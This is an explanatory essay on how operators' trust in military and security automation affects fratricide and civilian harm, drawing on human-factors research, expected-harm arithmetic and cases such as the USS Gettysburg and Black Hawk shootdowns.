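# How trust in military and security automation affects safety and civilian harm

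## Trust, reliance and the outcomes at stake

Armed forces, police and security services use automated systems to find threats, sort them and sometimes attack them. The people who work with these systems have to decide how far to follow the output, and researchers on trust in automation study how they decide and what happens when they get it wrong. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which later work still draws on for definitions, credits the engineer Thomas Sheridan with an early version of the central idea, that trust may govern how people deal with machines much as it governs how they deal with one another.

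Deciding whether to trust automation is hardest in air defence. A warship's combat system marks every aircraft in range as friendly, unknown or hostile. When a mark changes to hostile, the officer on watch must decide whether to fire. If the mark is right, she has seconds before a missile reaches the ship, but if it is wrong, firing kills the crew of a friendly jet or a few hundred airline passengers. She cannot inspect the calculation behind the mark and may have no time to ask anyone else. Fortune (2024) reported that attacks by Yemen's Houthi rebels have at times given sailors only seconds to decide. However, the evidence that an officer's trust in the system determines what she does is weaker than one would expect.

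### An attitude and a behaviour

Lee and See define *trust* as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the person is uncertain and vulnerable to the agent's failure. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as when the officer fires because the system has marked a target, or carries on because it has given no warning.

Other scholars have defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See prefer to define it as an attitude. They borrow from social psychology a sequence in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an act if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and the operator's confidence in her own skill can all change the act without changing the attitude. A researcher who defines trust as the act therefore can't distinguish the effect of the attitude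 from the effects of these other factors.

Suppose the officer distrusts the system because she has watched it mislabel two aircraft this week. But the track is closing and she has no time for a radio check, so she fires. The ship's log would show complete reliance, although a questionnaire filled in that morning would have shown low trust. Conversely, an operator who trusts an aid may leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

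*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a simulator study in which seventeen US Army aviators handled four simultaneous tasks, with an automated helper for each. The aviators could switch a helper on themselves or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dipped. Neither their general propensity to trust technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. The busier they felt, however, the more often they accepted the prompts. With only seventeen people, a simple correlation would have to reach about 0.48 to pass the usual significance test, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. The aviators also had little to lose in the simulator, so the study left out the exposure to failure that the definition of trust requires.

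Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, pooled published correlations between trust questionnaire scores and observed use and found a weighted mean of 0.15, which means that trust accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in use. The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six participants. In a later journal article, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reported that when experimenters make a system more reliable, trust ratings rise twice as fast as use.

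*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an experiment on advice from AI, reports a higher correlation of 0.425 between a trust scale and following the recommendation, or about 18 per cent of the variation. Its participants could look at the underlying evidence, and one who distrusted the system described having to check its claims. This access to evidence may explain the higher correlation, since distrust changes behaviour when people have something else to go on, and the officer with a closing track often has nothing else.

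### Trust that fits and trust that does not

Trust in an automated system can be too high or too low. *Calibrated trust* matches how reliable the system is for the task and conditions at hand. For example, a radar operator with calibrated trust believes the system's labels over open sea, where tests have confirmed them, but doubts them near an airline route, where tests have not. *Overtrust* is more trust than the system's reliability warrants. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) recounts that investigators partly blamed overtrust for the Patriot missile system's attacks on allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003. *Undertrust* is less trust than the system's reliability warrants, as when a patrol ignores a correct warning from its reconnaissance drone and walks into an ambush.

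Lee and See add a finer measure, resolution, which is how closely trust follows differences in capability. The Army aviators used automation about equally whether it was 70 or 90 per cent accurate, so their behaviour showed almost no resolution, though the five-minute trials may have been too short for them to notice the difference.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking for oneself, even against available evidence. For example, a guard might wave through a visitor because the scanner shows green, even though a knife handle is in plain view. Konaev and colleagues use the term as another name for excessive trust, but it is better to keep the two separate, because an exhausted guard may follow the scanner without trusting it much. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice that is correct or more reliable than the alternative.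 For example, an intelligence analyst who once saw software mistake a bus for a rocket launcher might now discard its labels even though they are more accurate than her own. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists past errors and people's inflated view of their own ability among the causes of aversion. The same person can move from overtrust to aversion. Konaev and colleagues describe users who begin with high expectations, meet an error, and then lose more confidence in the system than the error justifies.

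Misplaced reliance leads to *errors of commission*, in which people act on wrong automated advice, and *errors of omission*, in which they fail to act because the system gave no warning. Konaev and colleagues describe a simulator experiment that tested 25 pilots for both. Every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire alert, even though the other engine readings stayed normal. When the automation failed without an alert, for example by loading a wrong altitude, the pilots missed the failure 55 per cent of the time.

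An omission can be hard to recognise when it leads to a visible act. Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea. One hit its target after the crew had ejected, and the other narrowly missed. According to Marine Corps Times (2025), which reported on the Navy's inquiry, the jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and a false belief that two systems were working contributed to the error. The systems were Link 16, the data network between ships and aircraft, and IFF, the radio equipment that identifies friendly aircraft. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was down. Before the launch, they had assumed it was working because they had not been told of a fault, and this was the omission.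 The ship's team took the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile, but neither account attributes that judgement to a machine labelling it hostile.

### What the system leaves to the human

The point at which misplaced trust causes harm depends on the person's role. In one arrangement, the person uses a *decision-support system*, which is software that sorts information or recommends an action for them to accept or reject. Maven, which the US military uses to help select targets, is an example. The person's trust shows in how carefully they check a recommendation before accepting it. If they are distracted and do nothing, no attack follows.

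The default is reversed when a supervisor has a veto. In automatic mode, Patriot fires on what it has classified as a threat unless its crew stops it. In that mode it fits the definition of an *autonomous weapon system*, a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A distracted operator who does nothing has in effect consented to the firing, and she may have only seconds to stop it.

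Other systems act alone to protect their user. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter takes over the controls when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot may be unconscious by then. He chooses to rely on the system earlier, by leaving it switched on. Undertrust is the larger worry with such a system, because a pilot who turns it off loses its protection.

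These roles are less fixed than they look. An operator who approves every recommendation within a second or two has effectively stopped deciding. Designers can also give one weapon several modes, so a crew's role may change with the mode.

### What can go wrong, and for whom

"Safety" covers several outcomes in this field, and they befall different people:

- *Fratricide* is an attack on one's own or allied forces by mistake. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters, whose six crew members all survived, as Ryan, in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*, reported.
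- *Civilian harm* is death, injury or damage to civilians and civilian objects from a military or security operation. The cruiser USS Vincennes caused it on a large scale when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- Crews and aircraft can be lost without any attack, for instance when a pilot flies into a hillside that a warning system had detected.
- A missed threat is a missile that gets through because the crew held fire, or a weapon that a screener lets onto an aircraft.
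- Wrongful arrest is the characteristic harm in policing. A close relative comes from outside the security services: Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how the UK Post Office's faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, because people preferred the system's figures to substantial evidence against them.

Reducing missed threats often increases false alarms. In an invented example, ten missiles and two hundred friendly aircraft cross a ship's screens in a month. A warning threshold that catches nine of the missiles also flags four of the aircraft. Lowering the threshold enough to catch all ten missiles increases the number of flagged aircraft to twenty. If the sensors and the time to look stay the same, somebody has to choose between more missed threats and more false alarms.

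Whether to fire depends on how much harm each error would do. Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, *M* the harm from letting a missile through and *F* the harm from shooting down a friend. Firing has the lower expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or when *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). A captain who considers a missed missile nine times worse than a downed friend should fire at anything more than 10 per cent likely to be hostile. Nine in ten tracks at that threshold would be harmless. Rules of engagement exist partly to stop captains from reasoning this way, but captains still face pressure to do so, which shifts risk from the ship's crew to anyone else in the sky.

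The threshold also affects how operators behave later. According to Patton's review, operators respond slowly, or not at all, to a system that raises many false alarms, and when a system misses threats, they learn to doubt that no alarm means no threat. If a designer lowers the threshold to catch every threat, the crew may end up ignoring a real alarm.

Simply raising or lowering trust is therefore a poor remedy. Sceptical operators will reject more false warnings, but also more true ones. Accepting false warnings and rejecting true ones will both become less common only if people can tell when the system is right, or if the system itself improves.

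### What would count as evidence

To show that trust changes any of these outcomes, a study must measure trust, observe reliance, record the outcome, and rule out other causes.

Many studies measure trust poorly. Konaev and colleagues list questionnaires, brain recordings and behaviour among the methods in use, and Patton points out that researchers often treat use of a system as their measure of trust in it. Such a study cannot show that trust leads to use, because it uses the same measurement for both. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations, notes that its records show what users write next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. A weapon console's log has the same limitation. Counting how often people accept advice is also not enough. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues for asking whether they were correct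 to accept it, since a person may trust a system highly merely because it agrees with them.

Ranes and colleagues measured trust, observed reliance and recorded an outcome. Aviators who used the automation more scored better, but the scores were points in a simulator. The researchers also varied the automation's reliability and did not manipulate trust directly, so even a strong correlation with trust could have had other explanations.

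The Gettysburg inquiry examined a real outcome and partly reconstructed reliance on automation, but nobody had measured trust beforehand. The account also includes several other causes. TWZ reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, that an airborne early-warning aircraft had radar trouble, and that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group. The first reports on the Kuwaiti shootings gave only the outcome, and the cause was still under investigation.

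The best way to rule out other causes would be to give randomly chosen crews different accounts of the same system's track record, leave the system unchanged, and compare the crews' errors. Researchers can do this in a laboratory with students or with soldiers at a screen. No navy will do it with live missiles, and fratricides are too rare for a comparison between a few dozen crews to detect a difference. Few studies have all four parts. Experiments usually lack real outcomes, and accident inquiries lack a measure of what the operators thought of the system before it failed.

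## Models of how one operator's trust turns into errors

Few studies trace the effects of trust through to casualties, so researchers use models to reason about the steps in between. The main models describe one operator using one machine and draw more on cockpits, factories and laboratory tasks than on combat.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley proposed four terms that later reviewers, including Ibrahim and colleagues, still draw on. *Use* is an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation or using it too little. *Abuse* occurs when designers or managers automate a function, or install the resulting system, without due regard for how people will perform alongside it.

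Lee and See give real cases of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. At some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost some of their potential benefit.

Abuse is easier to overlook because it happens long before an accident. Suppose a navy automates aircraft tracking and leaves a sailor to watch for the tracker's mistakes. Nobody designed the sailor's job, which is whatever the engineers could not automate. Parasuraman and Riley argue that automation introduced this way can encourage both misuse and disuse. An operator's error may therefore begin with someone else's decision or with organisational pressure.

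To call something misuse or disuse, one needs a standard of correct use. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, takes its standard from decision theory, in which a rational operator relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Operators can fall short of this standard for reasons unrelated to trust. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists failing to notice that there is a choice between automated and manual control, as well as misjudging how useful each option would be. For example, a gunner who never realised that he could switch to manual tracking may rely on the automation too much even if he doesn't overtrust it.

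### What trust rests on

According to Lee and See, people base their trust on three kinds of information. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its past reliability. *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. An air-defence officer might trust her system because its labels have been right all month (performance), because she understands how it combines speed, height and radio replies (process), or because her instructors told her engineers designed it for crowded coastal waters (purpose).

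Operators can trust an automated system's purpose before they have seen how it performs. Lee and See describe an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators read a description of what the automation was for and trusted its purpose highly from the start. Crews often first learn about a new weapon in much the same way, through a briefing or a manual. Trust that rests on only one of the three bases tends to be fragile, so a crew that has only heard the briefing may lose confidence quickly after the first failure.

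Hearsay can also change trust. People usually respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this slowing, although the warning system had not changed. A rumour that makes a system sound more reliable than it is could presumably make a crew respond faster to both real and false warnings.

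Lee and See also ask how *specific* trust is. An officer whose trust has functional specificity may trust the system's tracking but doubt its identification of friendly aircraft. If her trust also has temporal specificity, she will trust the system less in the hour after a data link fails. She can do this only if she knows about the failure, and the sailors on watch aboard the Gettysburg did not know that their IFF was down.

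Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model sorts influences on trust by source. *Dispositional trust* is what a person brings along, shaped by factors such as age and culture. *Situational trust* depends on the context and type of task. *Learned trust* comes from experience with automation, including the system at hand. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak (2017) calls this the most detailed of several models on how trust might vary with the field in which people use a technology, though the field's role is only implicit in all of them. The models therefore give little guidance on whether a finding about factory controllers holds for a missile crew. One reason for caution is an experiment by Riley, reported by Lee and See, in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did.

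Lee and See add that a person's general tendency to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous, and matters less as the person gains experience. Air-defence crews rarely see their system engage a real threat, so they learn about it mainly from exercises. If the exercises are easier than combat, crews will learn to trust the system too much.

### A formula for expected harm

These theories explain why trust rises and falls, but they don't put a figure on the harm that follows. A simple formula can do this:

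*E* = *e*·*a*·*L*₁ + (1 − *e*)·*r*·*L*₂

*E* is the expected harm per output. The system's error rate, *e*, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The human accepts a wrong output with probability *a* and rejects a right one with probability *r*. Accepting a wrong output causes a loss of *L*₁, and rejecting a right one causes a loss of *L*₂.

Trust affects *a* and *r*, usually in opposite directions. If trusting the system more raises an officer's chance of accepting any output, right or wrong, by *k*, expected harm changes by *k* × [*e*·*L*₁ − (1 − *e*)·*L*₂]. The extra trust reduces harm if (1 − *e*)·*L*₂ is greater than *e*·*L*₁ and increases harm if it is smaller. When the two losses are equal, extra trust reduces harm if the system is right more than half the time.

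Other factors also affect *a* and *r*. Ibrahim and colleagues describe models in which reliance depends on how likely a person thinks the system is to be correct, how likely she thinks she is to be correct, and the stakes.

Who suffers from each error depends on the system's output. If the system labels an aircraft hostile, accepting a wrong label kills friendly forces or civilians, and rejecting a right one lets an attacker through. If it labels the aircraft harmless, accepting a wrong label lets an attacker through, and rejecting a right one kills friendly forces or civilians, so distrusting a weapon system is not always the cautious choice. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the crew of the Vincennes as having rejected a correct identification of the Iranian airliner as civilian. If this account is correct, the passengers died because the crew relied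 on the system too little.

### A worked example with rare threats

In an invented example, a ship's identification aid examines 1,000 tracks, of which 20 are hostile. It flags 95 per cent of the hostile tracks, or 19, and misses one. It also falsely flags 5 per cent of the 980 harmless tracks, or 49. Only 19 of its 68 flags, or 28 per cent, are therefore right.

An instructor could truthfully tell the crew that this aid is 95 per cent accurate, since it is wrong about only 50 tracks in 1,000. But *e* is 72 per cent among the flags, and about 0.1 per cent among the 932 tracks that the aid leaves unflagged. An officer deciding whether to fire on a flagged track needs the 72 per cent figure. If she instead assumes that each flag is 95 per cent likely to be right, she will badly overtrust the flags, even though the instructor's figure was correct.

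The gap arises because threats are rare. If *p* is the share of tracks that are hostile, *h* the detection rate and *f* the false-flag rate, the share of flags that are correct is *p*·*h* / [*p*·*h* + (1 − *p*)·*f*]. If only two tracks in 1,000 were hostile instead of twenty, about 4 per cent of the same aid's flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct in the original example, without losing any detections, engineers would have to cut the false-flag rate from 5 per cent to about 1.9 per cent.

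The crew could respond to the aid in several ways:

| What the crew does | Wrongful engagements | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every flag | 49 | 1 |
| Checks each flag, rejecting 80% of false flags and 10% of true ones | about 10 | about 3 |
| Ignores the aid and judges all 1,000 tracks alone, with 80% detection and 10% false alarms | 98 | 4 |
| Never fires | 0 | 20 |

Ignoring the aid is worse on both counts than accepting every flag. The crew's own judgement is correct for nine in ten harmless tracks, so with 980 harmless tracks it produces 98 wrongful engagements. Accepting every flag produces 49, and a check prevents about 39 of those. Algorithm aversion and blind acceptance would therefore both lead to avoidable deaths here.

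The check also lets through about two more hostile tracks than blind acceptance. On these figures, checking is better unless a missed threat is more than about 21 times as bad as a wrongful engagement. A captain who believes that one missile could sink the ship and that most falsely flagged tracks are empty drones might reasonably accept every flag, which would not be misuse by Dzindolet and colleagues' standard.

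If a wrongful engagement is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a missed threat, never firing gives less expected harm than even the careful check. The ratio could be that high if the harmless tracks are airliners and the hostile ones are small drones. A crew would then need better evidence than this aid and check provide before firing at anything.

The figures assume that the officer's check is imperfect. A harmless aircraft that confuses the aid, perhaps because it is flying low and not answering its radio, will often confuse her too. She therefore rejects only 80 per cent of the false flags, although her unaided judgement would clear 90 per cent of harmless tracks in general. But she has only 68 tracks to examine, so she can spend longer on each and miss fewer of the true threats.

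### Why people supervise a reliable system badly

Engineers can reduce the harm from wrong outputs by reducing *e*. But operators may check a better system less often, which raises *a*. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed research on this problem. As quoted by Kahn and colleagues (2026), it found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

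Checking takes effort, and a person who checks a reliable system almost never finds an error. In the worked example, an officer would have to check the 932 unflagged tracks to find the one missed threat. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people have limited time and mental capacity, and may accept an output without proper verification when a task demands more than they have. Experience can also mislead them. If an aid makes one error per hundred outputs, and the errors are independent, about 37 per cent of operators will see no error in their first hundred outputs, so their own experience will give them no reason to doubt the aid.

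Human-factors researchers had tended to associate automation bias with doing several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera also found it in people doing a single task, typically diagnosis, when the answer was complicated to verify. Relieving a targeting analyst of her other duties may therefore not be enough if she still has to search hours of video to confirm one target. Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing the mental load of the decision itself. But they describe the literature as fragmented. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

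Choosing sceptical operators may not reduce errors. Lee and See describe an experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency towards complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while those with low scores detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

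Better automation can reduce total harm even when operators catch a smaller share of its errors, provided the error rate falls far enough. Suppose an aid's error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, while its operators go from accepting 30 per cent of its errors to accepting 90 per cent. Accepted errors then rise from 3 to 4.5 per cent of all outputs. If the error rate instead falls to 2 per cent, accepted errors fall to 1.8 per cent, even with operators accepting 90 per cent of them. Any error rate below 3 per cent would improve on the original result, because operators can't accept more errors than the aid makes.

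This arithmetic is consistent with *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review focused on health care. It concluded that most research finds decision support improves performance overall, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it introduces. The calculation assumes that *L*₁ stays the same, but it may change. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who use AI for a long time may lose the skills they need to work without it. A crew that is out of practice at identifying aircraft by hand may do more damage during a rare failure than a crew that faces failures every week does in each one.

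### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

In the worked example, a crew would deal with 49 false alarms and one miss in every 1,000 tracks.

People tend to neglect alarms that are often false, which researchers call the "cry-wolf effect". *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites work by Sorkin and Woods suggesting that a person with an aid may do better than a person alone only when the aid's false-alarm rate is relatively low. Suppose that after a month of false alarms the crew rejects 95 per cent of the aid's false alarms, but also half of its true ones. The crew would make only two or three wrongful engagements, but would let through ten or eleven of the twenty hostile tracks, compared with four if it had worked without the aid.

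A crew sees a false alarm on the screen and has to deal with it, but it discovers a miss only when a missile arrives or a later review finds the error. After a miss, the crew can no longer treat unflagged tracks as safe. It has to watch all 1,000 tracks again, which leaves less time to check the 68 flags. The aid then saves little work, even though it is right about nearly every track it leaves unflagged.

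Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they blame designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the danger is. Telling a crew that ignores such a system to trust technology more is unlikely to help, because most of the alarms are false.

### Time, information and authority

All these calculations assume that the operator can reject an output. To do that, she needs time to look at it, evidence to judge it by, and permission to act on her judgement.

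If a missile is seconds away, she may have no time to check anything, in which case she follows a standing rule. If the rule is to fire on every flag, *a* is 1 and *r* is 0. If it is to hold fire, *a* is 0 and *r* is 1. Her own trust hardly matters then, so it is more useful to ask how much the person who wrote the rule trusted the system.

Even when there is a little time, *a* may be higher than the worked example assumes. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a report that automation bias in medicine is particularly strong when cases are ambiguous or rare, when time is short, and when the interface encourages people to accept the system's advice by default. Missile warnings can have all of these features, although clinicians and naval crews may well respond differently.

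An operator also needs evidence that the aid has not already used. If she has only the aid's own display, her rejections may be little better than random. Rejecting half the flags at random in the worked example would leave 24 or 25 wrongful engagements and 10 or 11 missed threats. She also cannot rely on how sure she feels. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which clinicians found ophthalmology cases easier with help from a conversational AI, and their confidence rose, including when their answers changed from correct to incorrect.

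An operator who has time and evidence may still lack the authority to override the system. In that case, *a* depends on her commander's trust, and a questionnaire about her own attitude would be a poor predictor of what happens.

The formula also treats outputs as independent events, but failures often occur together. For example, a broken IFF leaves a ship unable to recognise any friendly aircraft. An average over 1,000 tracks can therefore hide one very dangerous hour.

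Finally, trust can change how much risk people take. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) borrows the idea of *behavioural adaptation* from road-safety research, which found that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to other vehicles. The paper acknowledges that later work found the link between safety measures and risk-taking to be less simple than the economist Sam Peltzman first proposed. Still, a commander who trusts his ship's identification system might send friendly jets through airspace that he would once have closed. More friendly aircraft would then come within range, so more could be shot down even if the error rate and the crew's checking stayed the same. An experiment with a fixed number of tracks would not detect this extra harm.

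## How organisations shape trust in automation

The operator in these models takes her machine, her rules and her workload as given, but other people chose them. Commanders decide how fast she must work and which mode the weapon starts in. Personnel staff decide how many colleagues share her watch, and instructors decide which failures she sees in training. A *sociotechnical account* explains accidents by how people, machines, procedures and organisations interact, rather than by one faulty part. On this view, an operator who trusts a system too much has often learned to do so at work.

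The US Army and Navy have taught operators of similar weapon systems different habits. Kahn and colleagues (2024) compare the Army's Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's shipboard combat system, both of which can identify, track and fire on threats without human input. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, so an operator who left the default alone was relying on the machine even if she doubted its reliability. Critics described the Army's air-defence training as rote drill. The Navy gave several sailors the job of identifying a detected object, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system might be faulty.

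Superiors also shape how much operators rely on automation by what they reward and monitor. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions an automated plant where the night shift switched to manual control unless managers were present. The managers' presence kept operators using the automation but presumably didn't increase their trust in it.

### The work that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process control. She argued that the tasks left to operators include handling rare and confusing failures, and that automation takes away the practice that would prepare them for this.

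Operators of automated systems lose manual skill, and they also lose track of what the process is doing. People who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what it was doing. An operator who takes over from a failed automatic system doesn't have that time, and she needs more skill than normal because something unusual has gone wrong.

Engineers install a computer because it can make decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account, but they then ask a person to check that its decisions are good. Bainbridge called this an impossible task because the operator can judge only whether the computer's output looks acceptable.

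The single-operator models treat reliance as a choice between the machine's judgement and the operator's own. If Bainbridge is right, the operator may no longer be able to form a judgement of her own. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also worried that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had learned by running systems manually, which their successors would never acquire. If so, crews who learned the job before automation should cope better with its failures than crews who learned it afterwards, even when both trust it equally.

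Training does not always help either. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's argument to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

### Complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are dangerous because of their structure. These systems are highly *complex*, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways neither designers nor operators foresee, and *tightly coupled*, meaning that one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in. Small faults in such a system will sometimes combine in a way nobody planned for and spread before anybody understands them. Perrow called the result a "normal accident" because the system's structure makes it inevitable.

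In 1979, American missile-warning computers falsely reported a major Soviet nuclear attack. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that someone had inserted training data at the same time as a circuit briefly failed in a ground station. An officer might have correctly judged the reliability of both the computers and the ground station and still not have foreseen how they would interact.

Perrow doubted that better management could make complex, tightly coupled systems safe. They need central control because small errors spread quickly, but they also need local discretion because only the people close to a process can see what it is doing. Researchers on "high reliability organisations" reply that some organisations manage both, such as American aircraft carriers and submarines, which have excellent safety records and let authority move to experienced people when needed. But as Ding notes,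 many of the operations they studied were non-combat flying, in which safety didn't have to compete with other goals. A crew under missile attack does have to weigh safety against them.

### Practical drift and the Black Hawk shoot-down

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone while an AWACS radar aircraft controlled the airspace. Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organisations, reconstructed the shootdown in *Friendly Fire* (2000).

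The fighters' identification equipment gave no lasting sign that the helicopters were friendly. The Black Hawks were transmitting a code meant for flights outside the zone, because their crews didn't know that a different code applied inside it. An encrypted check also failed to produce a steady friendly reply, and investigators never settled why. The fighter pilots flew past to look at the Black Hawks and mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. The AWACS crew had been in contact with the Black Hawks earlier, but none of them objected.

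Snook traced the shootdown to *practical drift*, his term for the slow separation of practice from procedure, which had begun years earlier. Planners write rules for the worst day, when every unit depends on every other. On ordinary days units rarely affect one another, so the rules seem wasteful and each unit adapts them to its own work. Nothing goes wrong, which seems to justify the adaptation, but each unit still assumes that the others follow the rules as written. The written rules for the no-fly zone required fighters to search it before anyone else entered, but Army helicopters often went in first and stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. The F-15 pilots expected no friendly aircraft ahead of them and couldn't hear the helicopters that were there.

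Drift can turn calibrated trust into overtrust even when the operator and the machine stay the same. A missing reply is good evidence of an enemy only if friendly aircraft transmit the right code. Once the helicopter crews were using the wrong code, a missing reply was much weaker evidence, but nobody had told the fighter pilots.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attributes accidents to inadequate control rather than to a broken part. In her model, STAMP, an organisation stays safe by enforcing constraints, such as "fighters must not fire on friendly aircraft". Each level of the organisation controls the level below it and needs feedback about what happens there. A controller, whether a general or a piece of software, needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the process it controls and information to keep that model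 up to date. Control is often inadequate because a controller's model no longer matches the world.

Trust fits into this scheme as part of the operator's model of her equipment. The sailors on the Gettysburg believed that their IFF worked, and nobody had corrected them. Someone using a single-operator model would ask why they believed it. Leveson would also ask who was responsible for telling them otherwise, whether the equipment reported its own faults, and whether anyone senior would have noticed that the sailors hadn't been told. Bainbridge had asked for something similar when she wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously.

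In a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), Leveson argues that social and organisational factors matter at least as much as technical ones in well-investigated major losses, such as the Columbia space shuttle and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. Because the claim covers only these losses, and investigators who study management are more likely to find management failures, we can't use it to estimate how often organisations are to blame across all accidents.

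### Decisions made before the crew arrives

In *Machine Failing* (*Texas National Security Review*), Ding argues that Perrow and the high-reliability researchers study an organisation only after it has received its equipment, and so miss many of the dangerous decisions. American military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, which runs from requirements through design and development to testing. Operators mostly comment near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. They then receive systems with confusing displays, hazards the developers did not foresee, and known faults that nobody will pay to fix.

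In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships off Vietnam, wanted the Aegis display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA left the feature out, so during combat operators had to work this out from altitude readings taken at different times. In 1988 the crew of the Vincennes reported that a climbing airliner was descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a crew rejecting correct output, but if Ding is right, the sailors may have misread the output without distrusting it, in which case telling them to trust Aegis more wouldn't have helped.

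Distrust played a more direct part in the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. Ding reports that the captain couldn't understand some of the automated functions in the ship's new navigation system, so he routinely ran it in backup mode. That mode removed safeguards and let crew members at different stations take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled what. Sailors also ignored fault messages on a crowded display and regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid changing course by accident. The Navy hadn't consulted its own human-factors experts when it modernised the system, and it dismissed the ship's top officers after the collision.

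Ding's counterexample is the software used to plan the 2021 airlift from Kabul. An Air Force team called Kessel Run had developed it through repeated trials with users. When the software faltered under the load, the team fixed it within 12 hours with help from people in the operations centre. This is weak evidence that developing software this way prevents accidents, as Ding partly concedes. It comes from a single mission, and an error in scheduling flights is very different from an error in identifying a target.

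### A narrower job for air-defence crews

Software upgrades can also gradually reduce the operator's role. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied several accidents in detail. They argue that crews have moved from active control to passive supervision as designers handed more tasks to machines. In automatic mode, many short-range weapons, including the Goalkeeper, reportedly fire about six seconds after detecting a target. A supervisor would have to notice an error, understand it and abort the attack within that time.

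Bode and Watts believe that this practice has created a norm that nobody openly decided on. Each generation of designers and commanders inherits a small role for the operator and comes to see it as appropriate. They propose that a person has meaningful control only if she understands how the system selects targets, understands the situation around her, and can question the system's output.

The catalogue draws on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and presents its entries as indicative. A weapon's ability to respond in six seconds in automatic mode doesn't show how often crews use that mode. The norm is also hard to demonstrate, since the speed of missiles may be enough to explain why crews have a small role. A better test would be whether operators' roles also shrink in tasks where they have plenty of time.

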